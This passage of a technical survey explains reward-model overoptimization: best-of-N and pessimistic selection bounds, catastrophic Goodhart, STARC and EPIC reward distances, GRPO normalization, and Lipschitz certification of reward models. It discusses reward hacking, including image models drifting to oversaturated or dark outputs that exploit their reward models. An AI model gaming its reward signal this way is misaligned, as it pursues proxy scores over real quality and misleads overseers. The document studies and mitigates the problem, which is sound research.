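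With the best choice of N, the upper bound on best-of-N's regret is proportional to η^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Reducing η a thousandfold therefore lowers this bound only about a hundredfold, whereas the lower bound for all methods falls a thousandfold. A tighter analysis could not close this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct, for every N, a problem on which best-of-N loses roughly η^(2/3) or more. The best N also differs between prompts and depends on quantities that developers usually do not know.

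Best-of-N reaches the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under the stricter condition that the largest ratio π_comparison(y) / π_base(y), not just the average, is moderate.

### A more cautious way to select

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to give each response the probability

π_base(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ) / β.

This is the best policy when the penalty is β times the χ² divergence, which grows with the squared ratio of the new probability to the old one, instead of the KL divergence. The algorithm works in three steps:

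1. It samples N responses from the base policy and scores them.
2. It finds the cut-off λ for which the weights max(0, r(y) − λ) / β average 1 over the sample.
3. It goes through a further set of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random sample.

The weights grow linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as they do with a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, this method can make a response at most about 21 times as likely, while a KL penalty can make it up to 485 million times as likely. In the example above, setting β to 0.001 gives the good response a probability of 98% and the overrated one 2%, for an average true reward of 0.88. Drawing more samples doesn't lower this average. A KL penalty with a well-chosen β would reach 0.87 here, but Huang and colleagues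 cite earlier work showing that on some problems it cannot match the χ² guarantee.

With β set to about η/√C, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times η√C, which matches the lower bound for all methods. Choosing this β requires knowing η and C, so developers have to tune β in practice.

The experiments support the theory mainly for weak reward models. On elementary school math, with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters and N = 8,192, best-of-N lowered the accuracy of the small language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6% relative to a single sample. InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favors InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N.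 They suspect the differences are often small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, which makes the two kinds of coverage coincide.

### Large errors at a small KL divergence

A policy can stay close to the reference on average and still give a few extremely overrated responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when this makes a KL penalty fail. They write the score as the sum of true quality and an error, and show that the outcome depends on the error's tail, or how quickly very large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

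If the scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any chosen average score and any chosen KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves both. The proof constructs such a policy by making all responses above a high threshold more likely. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for large x. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average score by about 10 or more and adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Raising the probability of scores above one million to 0.001% increases the average by at least as much and adds 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, e^(−x), raising the two probabilities to the same levels would require about 10 nats each.

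If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference cannot have a much higher average quality, so almost all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce them. Capping the scores prevents the problem, but a cap can introduce other errors if true quality has a heavy tail.

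Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. In the example with normal distributions, the average error also grows, but average quality still rises by s_V²/β.

Independence is essential. One of their counterexamples gives quality a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds a normal error with a variance of 4 only when quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but extreme scores now come almost entirely from mediocre responses. Selecting ever higher scores therefore cannot raise the average quality without limit. (The paper gives the limiting average as 0, but the selection favors the upper edge of the noisy range, so the limit is 1.)

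In 2024, Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random sequences of tokens. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Changing the policy to output the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

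These results suggest that two models of that time had light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of possible texts. Light tails also do not rule out reward hacking, which earlier experiments had found in reward models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in practice errors depend on quality, so responses with large errors tend to be bad.

### Distances that predict the worst loss

The bounds so far apply to particular methods of selection or training. A more general question is how much two rewards can differ before a policy optimized for one does badly on the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the raw distance between two rewards' scores is a poor guide to this, because nearly identical rewards can rank policies in opposite orders.

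A STARC distance therefore removes the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, in three steps:

- **Standardizing.** It removes bonuses that cancel out over time, and replaces the rewards for different outcomes of an action by their average.
- **Rescaling.** It divides each reward function by a measure of its size.
- **Comparing.** It measures the distance between the two results.

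Let J(π) be the average total true reward of a policy π, and let d be the STARC distance between the true and the proxy reward. If the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any two rewards, there are policies π₁ and π₂ for which the proxy makes the same choice and the loss is at least L × (highest J − lowest J) × d, with another constant L > 0. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance by at most constant factors.

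The constants can be very large for language models. Suppose that a prompt has a million possible responses, half with a true reward of 0 and half with a true reward of 1. The proxy scores them all correctly except for one response with a true reward of 0, which it scores 2. A policy that maximizes the proxy always gives this response, so it gets a true reward of 0 when it could have got 1. If the last two steps use Euclidean length, the distance is only about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 2, so U must be at least 250. If they use the largest absolute value instead, the distance is 2, the maximum, but computing it would require finding the one bad response.

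EPIC, an earlier distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, guarantees neither bound. It removes bonuses that cancel out over time, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two reward functions over independently chosen states and actions. Because they are chosen independently, some of the resulting transitions may never happen in the environment. If two reward functions assign the same enormous values to impossible transitions but opposite values to possible ones, their correlation is close to 1 and their EPIC distance is close to 0, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Conversely, two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive EPIC distance but rank all policies identically.

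EPIC has a regret bound, but it is relative to the overall size of the reward function, including such rewards, and not to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. EPIC is deliberately independent of the environment, so it can be used when nobody knows how the environment works. Computing a STARC distance requires at least samples of what happens after each action.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance and 0.873 for a STARC version with a different measure of size. Estimates from samples were less accurate in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimated distance was about 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, which should have had a distance of 0, and 1.71 for two opposite rewards. The estimates therefore ranked the rewards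 in the expected order, but their absolute values were unreliable.

EPIC's weaknesses mostly disappear for a reward model that scores a single complete response, because there are no later states or impossible transitions. In this case, EPIC is half the Euclidean distance between the standardized scores, weighted by how often each response occurs. The difference between the two distances matters mainly for agents that act in several steps.

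### Dividing by the spread of a group's scores

Training algorithms can magnify errors well before the policy nears its optimum. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ. The division gives all prompts a similar influence even if their scores vary on different scales.

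The scores {5.01, 5.00, 5.00, 4.99} and {9, 5, 5, 1} both average 5. Their standard deviations are about 0.0071 and 2.83, so the advantages are {1.41, 0, 0, −1.41} in both cases, and a difference of 0.01 points from the average has the same effect on training as a difference of 4 points.

The advantages in the first group are also far more sensitive to errors. Raising the second score from 5.00 to 5.02 changes its advantage from 0 to 1.34 in the first group, but only to 0.005 in the second. For groups of three or more, the absolute condition number of this step is exactly 1/σ, if the changes in scores and advantages are both measured as Euclidean lengths. It is about 141 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, and it grows without limit as the scores move closer together. In a group of two, any difference between the scores, however small, gives advantages of +1 and −1, which swap when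 the order of the scores changes.

Division by a positive number cannot change the sign of an advantage or the ratios between advantages in a group. What it changes is how much one group counts relative to others. *RAGEN-2* makes this visible with a bound on the gradient, the direction and size of the update. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show that without the division, the part of the gradient that comes from a prompt's scores has a length of at most

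σ × G,

where G is the root-mean-square length of the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities. The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-square sizes of its factors. After the division, the advantages have a root-mean-square size of 1, so the limit becomes G for every group. The division thus raises the limit for the first group 141-fold and lowers it for the second nearly threefold.

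Magnifying small differences is useful if the differences are real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise, so the variance in a group is approximately the variance of quality plus the variance of noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one group, 90% of that group's variance is noise. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 in another group, noise contributes less than 0.1%. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation gives both groups the same variance, so the mostly random group has as much influence as the informative one.

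### Training with and without the division

Li and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight responses per prompt and a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative writing section of ArenaHard, another benchmark, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. The number of clearly different responses to the same prompt also increased a little.

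Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two rewards that combine quality and diversity. Removing the division helped in nearly all measurements, but the ArenaHard win rate fell slightly for one of these rewards, from 69.7% to 68.8%. The win rates come from an LLM judge, so they don't directly measure true quality. The results fit the noise explanation, but Li and colleagues did not separately vary the amount of noise in the reward model.

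In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) connect the division to reward hacking in image generation. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with reward models that gave similar images almost the same score. With HPSv2, the scores kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. *Pref-GRPO* attributes this to an "illusory advantage", in which the division turns tiny differences in score into large advantages. As this explanation predicts, the images deteriorated earlier with HPSv2, whose scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's.

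The proposed remedy compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. To separate the effect of win rates from that of a different reward model, the researchers also computed win rates from the original UnifiedReward scores. Using these win rates as rewards greatly reduced the darkening and raised the score on their benchmark from 63.6 to 64.3. A reward model trained to compare pairs raised the score to 69.5.

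However, this experiment does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because *Pref-GRPO* also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. In a group of eight images without ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 4. After the division, the advantages always range from −1.53 to 1.53, so tiny differences still get full weight. Win rates do limit the influence of outliers, since an image with an exceptionally high score could otherwise have an advantage of up to 2.65. This limit could explain the improvement, so the experiment does not show how much of the reward hacking the small standard deviations caused.

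Another test suggests that random errors are not the main problem. Reversing 10% of the pairwise comparisons at random lowered the benchmark score only from 69.5 to 67.9. Unlike random reversals, which favor no particular style, a consistent preference for dark images pushes every update in the same direction.

### Why binary rewards behave differently

The division does little harm when rewards are binary and reliable, as in mathematics problems whose answers software can check. Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on such problems, with and without the division. Average accuracy was 23.4% with it and 23.5% without it. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4% in both cases.

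Li and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise. Binary scores are also either equal or a full point apart. In a group of eight, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, when exactly one answer is right or exactly one is wrong. The largest is 0.5, when half are right. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies the differences by between 2 and 3, compared with 141 in the earlier example. If all answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

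GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards still causes some distortion. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. The division can also magnify the effect of a wrong binary verdict. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but a judge accepts one, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. Leaving out the division shrinks the mistaken update but does not correct its sign. Advantage-sign certificates target sign errors, while gradient regularization changes the training objective.

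### What dropping the division costs

Without the division, the size of the updates depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the reward part of the gradient 10 times as large relative to the KL penalty, so developers may have to adjust β and the learning rate for each reward model. Prompts with widely spread scores also dominate training, even if the spread comes from a single badly overrated response.

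Removing the division by the standard deviation also reduces the influence of rare successes on difficult tasks. If one of 16 attempts succeeds and the reward is binary, the successful attempt's advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. This may explain a large difference in *RAGEN-2*, which compares algorithms for training agents that act in several steps. In FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ice and a reward only for reaching the goal, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9%, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 23.2%. The two were equal or nearly equal on the other three tasks, a box-pushing puzzle and two kinds of mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss depends on response length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

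Other parts of the training objective can also dominate when the scores produce only small updates. The KL penalty and any bonus for varied output apply to every prompt, including those whose responses all score about the same. *RAGEN-2* finds that agents can then drift towards reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the task.

Its remedy is to rank the prompts in each batch by the variance of their rewards and train only on the highest-ranked ones, which together account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. With GRPO, this filter raised the success rate on the box-pushing puzzle from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. The filter cannot distinguish variance caused by better decisions from variance caused by luck. When the researchers compared runs with and without the filter on increasingly slippery ice in FrozenLake, the filter's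 benefit largely disappeared once at least 80% of the movement was random.

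## Bounding and estimating the Lipschitz constant of a reward model

The Lipschitz constant of a reward model limits how much a small change to a response can change its score, before selection or training magnifies the error. Most methods for finding it treat the score as a function of the token embeddings, the input vectors that represent the tokens, and use the Euclidean distance between inputs. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a response of 200 tokens is a point in a space with 819,200 dimensions.

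Luo and colleagues note that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. Practical methods either derive an upper bound from the network's weights, which holds for every input in a region, or estimate the constant from below using particular inputs at which the score changes quickly.

An upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant can guarantee that a preference survives small perturbations. If the scores of two responses differ by m, and each response's embedding moves by less than m / (2L), then each score moves by less than m / 2 and the order stays the same. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 10, this holds for changes shorter than 0.025. If the true constant is only 0.1, the order is safe for changes up to 2.5, so a loose bound can greatly understate how large a change is safe.

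### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A simple neural network alternates matrices with activation functions. A matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a difference, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

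Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(10x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(0.1x₂),

and its second layer computes the score 0.1h₁ + 10h₂. The spectral norm of the first matrix is 10, and that of the second is √(0.1² + 10²), also about 10. The product bound is therefore 100. But the factors of 10 and 0.1 cancel, and the score is simply ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). It is steepest where both inputs are positive, with a gradient of (1, 1) and a length of √2, or 1.41. The bound is about 71 times too high.

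The first layer stretches x₁ the most, but the second layer is most sensitive to h₂, which depends only on x₂. The product would be accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. Each additional layer is another place where these directions can differ.

Nearly all reward models are transformers, whose skip connections make the problem worse. Each block adds its result φ(x) to its input x, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. A transformer with 32 layers has 64 such blocks, since each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Even if φ had a constant of only 1 in every block, the product bound would be 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. For a margin of 1, this bound would guarantee the preference only against changes smaller than about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is far too small to be useful.

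Finding the exact spectral norm of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so developers usually estimate it with power iteration. This method multiplies a random vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling it each time, until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early therefore gives a bound that is too low and a guarantee that may be false. In a plain network with 64 matrices, underestimating each norm by 1% makes the product of the norms 47% too low. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the norm from above.

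### Tighter bounds from optimization

SeqLip, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues review, accounts for how well neighboring layers line up. It compares the direction of one matrix's largest output with the input direction that the next matrix amplifies most. The activation functions between them can have slopes anywhere from 0 to 1, and SeqLip searches for the slopes that line up the two directions best. In the example, the directions are almost perpendicular, and SeqLip's formula lowers the bound from 100 to about 10. The rest of the gap comes from the formula's conservative treatment of each matrix's second-largest singular value.

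If the directions in a very wide network were random and independent, and the other singular values were negligible, each pair of neighboring layers would lower the bound by a factor of π. Ten layers have nine such pairs, so the bound would fall by a factor of π⁹, or nearly 30,000. Training makes the layers depend on each other, so real networks may not show this reduction.

LipSDP uses more information about the activation functions. If the input of a ReLU unit changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δh between 0 and Δz, which implies

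Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each unit i a weight τᵢ ≥ 0 and searches for the smallest number t such that

(Δscore)² + 2 Σ τᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ t‖Δx‖²

for all possible values of Δx and Δh. The sum is never negative for a real change in the input, so (Δscore)² is at most t‖Δx‖², and √t is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the example, weights of 0.02 and 200 allow t = 2. The bound is then √2, exactly the true constant.

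This accuracy takes a lot of computation and memory. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over matrices, and its main matrix has a row and a column for every input and every neuron. With 100,000 neurons, the matrix has 10 billion entries, which fill 80 gigabytes if the solver stores them all in double precision. Large reward models have many more neurons. LipMIP, another method in the review, can find exact constants for ReLU networks on a bounded region by integer programming, but it also requires too much computation for large networks. LipSDP and LipMIP both assume layers made of matrices and simple activation functions, so neither directly handles a transformer's attention.

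### Why attention has no global constant

In attention, each token's output is a weighted average of the vectors of all tokens in the text, multiplied by a matrix V. The weight that token i gives to token j grows exponentially with a scaled product of their vectors, calculated with a learned matrix A, so the weights depend on the same vectors being averaged.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and token i gives token j a weight proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10. The first token gives all three a weight of 1/3, so its output is 0. Raising the first token's value slightly shifts weight from −10 to 10. The slope of its output with respect to that value is the variance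 of the three values plus 1/3, or 67. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the slope is 6,667, and it grows without limit as they move farther apart.

Kim and colleagues propose a version of attention that is Lipschitz for all inputs. It applies the same matrix to both vectors being compared, then calculates the attention weights from the squared distances between the results instead of their dot products. Their bound on its Lipschitz constant still grows with the number of tokens, slightly faster than its square root.

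Standard attention also has a finite constant if its inputs cannot become arbitrarily large. Transformers normalize each token's vector before it enters attention, which limits its length to some value R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n such vectors the Lipschitz constant of a single attention head (one of several that run in parallel) is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

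where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. For a fixed R, the bound grows like √n, so a text four times as long has a bound about twice as high. They also prove that some inputs reach this growth rate at realistic lengths. These inputs consist of one vector in one place and n − 1 identical vectors in another. In contrast, if all n vectors are identical, the local constant is just ‖V‖, however long the text is.

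The bound is large even for short texts. Castin and colleagues calculate a quantity that is at most ‖A‖R² and find values of roughly 100 to 1,000 for BERT and GPT-2. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, the bound for one head is about 3,500. Multiplying bounds of this size over 12 layers gives more than 10⁴².

Normalization is also steep for some inputs. Dividing a vector by its length multiplies small changes perpendicular to it by one over that length, so the effect is largest for vectors near zero. Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalization, the standard form, becomes arbitrarily steep as a vector's entries approach each other. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the steepness finite but possibly still very large.

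### Attention on real text

Castin and colleagues also measured local Lipschitz constants on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. They fed each passage through a model, recorded the vectors entering an attention layer, and used power iteration to find the direction in which a small change would move the layer's output most. In two pretrained versions of BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the length, so a text 16 times as long had a constant about twice as large.

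In pretrained GPT-2, however, the Lipschitz constant sometimes grew faster than √n. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed R, because the size of GPT-2's vectors after normalization tended to change with the length of the text. The fourth-root pattern therefore does not hold for all trained language models, and it is uncertain whether it would continue for responses with thousands of tokens.

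An attention layer's Lipschitz constant measures the change in all tokens' outputs together, so it can grow without making a reward model's score steeper. If every token gives most of its attention to the same token, changing that token moves all n outputs, and their combined movement is √n times the movement of each one. A typical reward model computes its score from the last token's vector alone, although later layers can carry changes in the other vectors into that one.

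Luo and colleagues report a more recent bound by Yudin and colleagues that uses the attention weights at a particular input. One of its factors is the steepness of the softmax, the function that turns the products into weights. This factor is 0.5 when a token divides its attention equally between two tokens, about 0.02 when the split is 99 to 1, and zero when it attends to only one token. The bound can therefore be much lower for texts where attention is clearly concentrated. Because the weights change with the input, a bound calculated at one text is not guaranteed to hold in a wider region around it.

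### Networks built to have a small constant

Developers can build a network whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance, instead of bounding the constant of a finished one. Brau and colleagues describe designs in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, usually because its matrix is orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the product bound does not grow with depth. Developers can encourage orthogonality with a penalty during training, compute an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, or allow only updates that keep the matrix orthogonal.

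*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used the last approach to train image classifiers with 1 and 2 billion parameters. The network combines information from different parts of an image without attention, by shifting some of the numbers at each position to neighboring positions. This shift leaves the total length unchanged.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the larger model classified 57.0% of test images correctly. On 41.2% of test images, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same under every change of length up to 36/255, which is the length of a change to one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. A separate model trained for changes of length up to 1 was correct on 41.0% and provably stable on 22.4%. Doubling the parameters from 1 to 2 billion raised these two stable shares by 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points.

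These results show that a model as large as some reward models can have a small Lipschitz constant, but the method does not transfer directly to reward models. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for changes as large as those certified for convolutional image classifiers. The Lipschitz variants of transformers serve mainly to stabilize training.

A limit on the constant also restricts which functions a network can represent. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that certain residual networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1 on a closed and bounded region. A reward model has a single output, so the limit need not prevent it from approximating the ideal score if that score also has a constant of 1, but nobody knows whether it does.

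Software that certifies a classifier can give wrong results even when the theorem behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe researchers who found exploitable flaws in one such program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, but attacks found many changes within the certified distance that altered the classifier's answer.

### Smoothing a model with random noise

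Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the base model's weights or Lipschitz constant, and it works for transformers. To apply it to a preference between responses A and B, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in A's embeddings.
2. Score the noisy version of A and check whether it beats B.
3. Repeat this many times and prefer A if it wins more than half of the comparisons.

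Let p be the probability that A wins under this noise. The probit Φ⁻¹(p) converts p into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem that the probit, as a function of A's original embeddings, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This holds for any base model, however steep.

A simple case shows where the constant 1/σ comes from. Suppose A wins everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and loses everywhere on the other, and its embeddings lie on the winning side, at distance D from the boundary. The noise changes the result only if its component towards the boundary exceeds D. The probability of winning is therefore Φ(D/σ), and its probit is D/σ, which changes by 1/σ for each unit of distance. No other base model can make the probit change faster.

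The smoothed preference reverses only when p falls below 50%, where the probit is 0. Changing the embeddings by less than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

therefore cannot reverse it. This distance is the certified radius. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, it is 0.233.

### How many model calls a certificate needs

In practice, p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy runs. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which puts a lower confidence limit for p into the formula. If A wins 990 of 1,000 comparisons, the standard Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower limit of about 97.6% at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is then 0.198 instead of 0.233.

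The number of calls to the reward model grows quickly with the radius. If A wins all N comparisons, the lower limit on its win probability at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). Certifying a radius of 2σ therefore takes at least 301 calls, 3σ takes 5,114, and 4σ takes about 218,000, with one more call in each case to score B. A larger σ would increase the radius without more calls, but it also makes the noisy inputs less like real text, so A may win less often even if it is the better response.

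This much computation might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but during training, 1,000 calls for each of 4,096 responses would be about 4.1 million calls per batch.

A judge that can also declare a tie has three possible verdicts. The radius is then

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most and second most likely verdicts. If these are 45% and 30%, the radius is about 0.2σ even though no verdict has a majority. Delattre and colleagues stress that the confidence limits must then hold for all the verdicts at once. They find that some earlier work divided the permitted error incorrectly, and they propose a method that groups unlikely outcomes to get tighter limits.

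The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so it guarantees nothing if training uses the original scores. With σ = 0.1 and 819,200 dimensions, the noise also has a typical length of about 91, more than 400 times the certified radius of 0.198. A reward model not trained on such noisy inputs may score them inaccurately. The certificate would still be valid, but the preference it certifies could be wrong.

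### Estimates from gradients

The simplest lower bound on a reward model's Lipschitz constant is the length of the score's gradient with respect to the input embeddings. This length is the local Lipschitz constant at that input, so the constant over any region containing the input must be at least as large. Because a reward model has a single output, one backward pass computes the whole gradient. A layer with many outputs requires more work, which is why Castin and colleagues needed power iteration.

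For preferences, the relevant gradient is the gradient of the margin between the two scores. The two responses are separate inputs, so changing both can move the margin at a rate of up to √(g_A² + g_B²), where g_A and g_B are the lengths of their gradients. Both scores depend on the prompt, so the developer must subtract one score's prompt gradient from the other's before measuring the length.

An LLM judge's verdict is either A or B, so it has no useful gradient. If the judge gives its verdict immediately, a developer with access to its weights can instead take the gradient of the log-odds of the two verdict tokens. If the judge first samples an explanation, a gradient calculated for that one explanation doesn't capture how the input affects the explanation.

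The gradient at one input can be much shorter than the Lipschitz constant of the region containing it. In the two-layer example, the gradient has length 1.41 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, −1) and 0 at (−1, −1). Someone who tested only the last point would conclude that the score is insensitive to small perturbations.

Gradient ascent can search a chosen ball of embeddings for steeper changes in the score. It starts from the original embeddings and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. If a step leaves the ball, the search moves back to the nearest point inside it. The change in score divided by the distance from the starting point gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over the ball. The search can also minimize the score or look directly for the point with the largest gradient norm.

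Finding the largest gradient can be difficult. In a network with ReLU units, the gradient is constant within each region where the same units are active, so small steps within a region do not show where the gradient is larger. Castin and colleagues found that gradient ascent also worked poorly for the local constant of attention, because the search could get stuck in many places. They got much higher constants by constructing inputs from the eigenvectors of A. A search that finds only small gradients therefore does not show that a model is insensitive.

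### Extrapolating to the steepest point

CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues also review, estimates the greatest gradient length in a ball from random samples. It computes the length of the gradient at random points in the ball and records the largest value in each batch. Extreme-value theory describes the forms that the distribution of these maxima can take when the batches are large. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the maxima and uses that endpoint as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

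This method works on large networks and is often accurate, but it doesn't guarantee a bound. If the score is very steep in a region that makes up one millionth of the ball, a sample of 10,000 points misses that region 99% of the time. When it does, the fitted distribution describes only the less steep part of the ball, and its upper end can be far below the true constant. CLEVER's estimate can also be too high, so it isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

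### Comparing pairs of texts

Finite differences require only scores, so they also work for a model that a developer can reach only through an online service. Given two texts u and v, the ratio

|r(u) − r(v)| / distance(u, v)

is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over any region that contains both. If the scores are 4.1 and 3.5 and the distance is 0.3, the constant is at least 2. Comparing many pairs and taking the largest ratio improves the bound. The distance can be any valid one, such as the number of edits or the distance between vectors from a separate sentence-encoding model.

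Both ends of the comparison are real texts, unlike points in a ball of embeddings. However, the largest ratio often comes from two texts that are very close together, where errors such as rounding affect the ratio most. If two texts are 0.001 apart and a rounding error changes one score by 0.003, the ratio is 3 even if the function is flat. Repeating each measurement, or leaving out pairs below some minimum distance, reduces this problem.

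### Why random probes miss the steepest direction

Adding random noise to the embeddings and measuring the change in score is tempting because it needs no gradients. But in a space with many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a small step of fixed length in a random direction, the average change in score, as a share of the change in the steepest direction, is approximately

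√(2 / (πd)),

where d is the number of dimensions. For one embedding with 4,096 numbers, this is 1.2%. For a response of 200 such tokens, it is 0.09%.

Trying more random directions improves the estimate slowly. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically reaches about 5% of the steepest slope, and the best of a million about 8%. The probability that a single direction reaches 10% is less than one in a billion. A single backward pass finds the steepest direction. Without gradients, measuring the slope along each dimension separately would take 4,096 changed inputs for one token and 819,200 for the whole response.

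Random probes can still estimate the slope in the steepest direction, which is the length of the gradient. The average squared slope over random directions equals the squared length of the gradient divided by the dimension d. Multiplying the root-mean-square slope by √d therefore estimates the length, typically to within about 7% with 100 directions. For example, if random steps in 4,096 dimensions have a root-mean-square slope of 0.05, the score looks almost flat, but the length of the gradient is 64 × 0.05, or 3.2. This method works only if the steps are short enough for the score to change almost linearly, and it measures the slope only at the starting point, not in steeper regions nearby.

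The slope in the steepest direction may overstate what policy training can exploit, because a policy can produce only text and may be unable to move the embeddings in that direction.

### What a bound on embeddings implies for text

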